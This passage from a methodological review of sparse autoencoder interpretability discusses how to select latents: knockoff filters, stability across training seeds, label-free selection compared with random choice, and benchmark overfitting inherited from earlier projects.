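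The method needs little computation, but its initial filter discards 98% of the dictionary, including any rare latent that tracks sentiment well. Knockoffs also don't estimate accuracy on new texts, and the paper's 77.4% is the classifier's accuracy on its own training sentences. Because knockoffs are random, a second draw could produce a different list of latents. Enkhbayar did not test this.

### Choosing latents without labels

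Another approach is to narrow the dictionary before using labels, for example by keeping only latents that reappear when the SAE is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in the other SAE.

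On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The stable latents contributed much more to reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% against 11%).

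This makes stability a reasonable filter, but it can discard real information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs lay in largely the same region of the activation space. Each run seemed to divide that region differently, so a concept could be present in every dictionary even if no single latent reappeared across runs.

Stability also falls sharply as the dictionary grows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 92% of latents had a match in a second run with 512 latents, 87% with 4,096, and 54% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93% for an SAE with 15 latents, and contrasts this with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. A researcher who picked the most stable dictionary would therefore nearly always pick a small one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends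 reporting stability alongside reconstruction, which is sensible as long as readers compare dictionaries of similar size.

Two latents with similar directions may still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this in a vision model by checking whether switching off a latent in one SAE has the same effect as switching off its match in another. Of 512 strong matches at one layer, 208 failed the test. None of 4,608 deliberately mismatched pairs passed, so the test was not too easy.

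This check requires training more dictionaries, though fewer than 96 may be enough. With four extra runs, a latent that reappears half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of reappearing in all four and looking stable. The runs must also start from different random directions. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that decoder directions can stay close to their starting values while the loss falls, so runs with the same starting directions could match for that reason alone.

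Stability gives no information about which latent tracks cooking. If half of the 16,384 latents in a dictionary pass the stability filter, the later search can still use up to 13 bits of information from the labels, instead of 14, and the best noise latent will score almost as high as before.

Other label-free criteria have a poor record outside interpretability. *Worse than Random* (Rajabinasab, Houle and colleagues, 2027) compared eight methods for selecting features without labels against random choice, on 23 datasets, mostly of gene measurements or images. No method was significantly better than random choice for any of five classifiers or for clustering. Results were more than two standard deviations below the random average in 34% of cases and more than two above it in 21%. Three of the methods even had a small amount of hidden supervision, because they need the number of clusters and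 the study set it to the true number of classes, but they still had no significant advantage.

This study did not test SAE latents, and random choice was more likely to work in its setting. The methods kept at least 0.5% of the features, often dozens or more, and in most of the datasets almost any such subset contained enough information. By contrast, one random SAE latent would be useless for detecting cooking. On an artificial dataset with a few relevant features among many irrelevant ones, two simple label-free methods clearly beat random choice. Anyone who proposes a label-free filter for SAEs should therefore compare it with random choice, averaged over many draws. Rajabinasab and colleagues used 100, and the comparison requires almost nothing beyond the labels needed for scoring.

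### Choices inherited from earlier projects

None of these controls covers choices that other people made before the project began. Suppose 20 teams each try ten variants of a method on the same public test set. Luck inflates the best of the 200 scores as much as if one researcher had tried every variant. A new team that adopts the published variant with the best score and tests it once on the same texts will get the same inflated score, but its label record will contain only one attempt.

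The easiest remedy is new test data. Shi and colleagues ran their additional analyses on a different section of the newspaper data to avoid tuning on the standard test sentences. Several later steering studies have reused AxBench's concepts. At the prices Wu and colleagues paid, training texts for 500 new concepts would cost about $4. If GPT-4o mini wrote these texts, as it did the originals, they would share the same quirks, so using a different writer would make a stronger test.

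The label record could also have a row for inherited choices, listing any benchmark whose published results guided the choice of layer, dictionary or scoring rule. Wu and colleagues, for instance, describe the Gemma Scope SAEs as the best available for Gemma models, a judgement that presumably rests on earlier evaluations. The row can't show how much the earlier results matter, but researchers could measure that by scoring the same method on the old concepts and on new ones written after all the choices were final.
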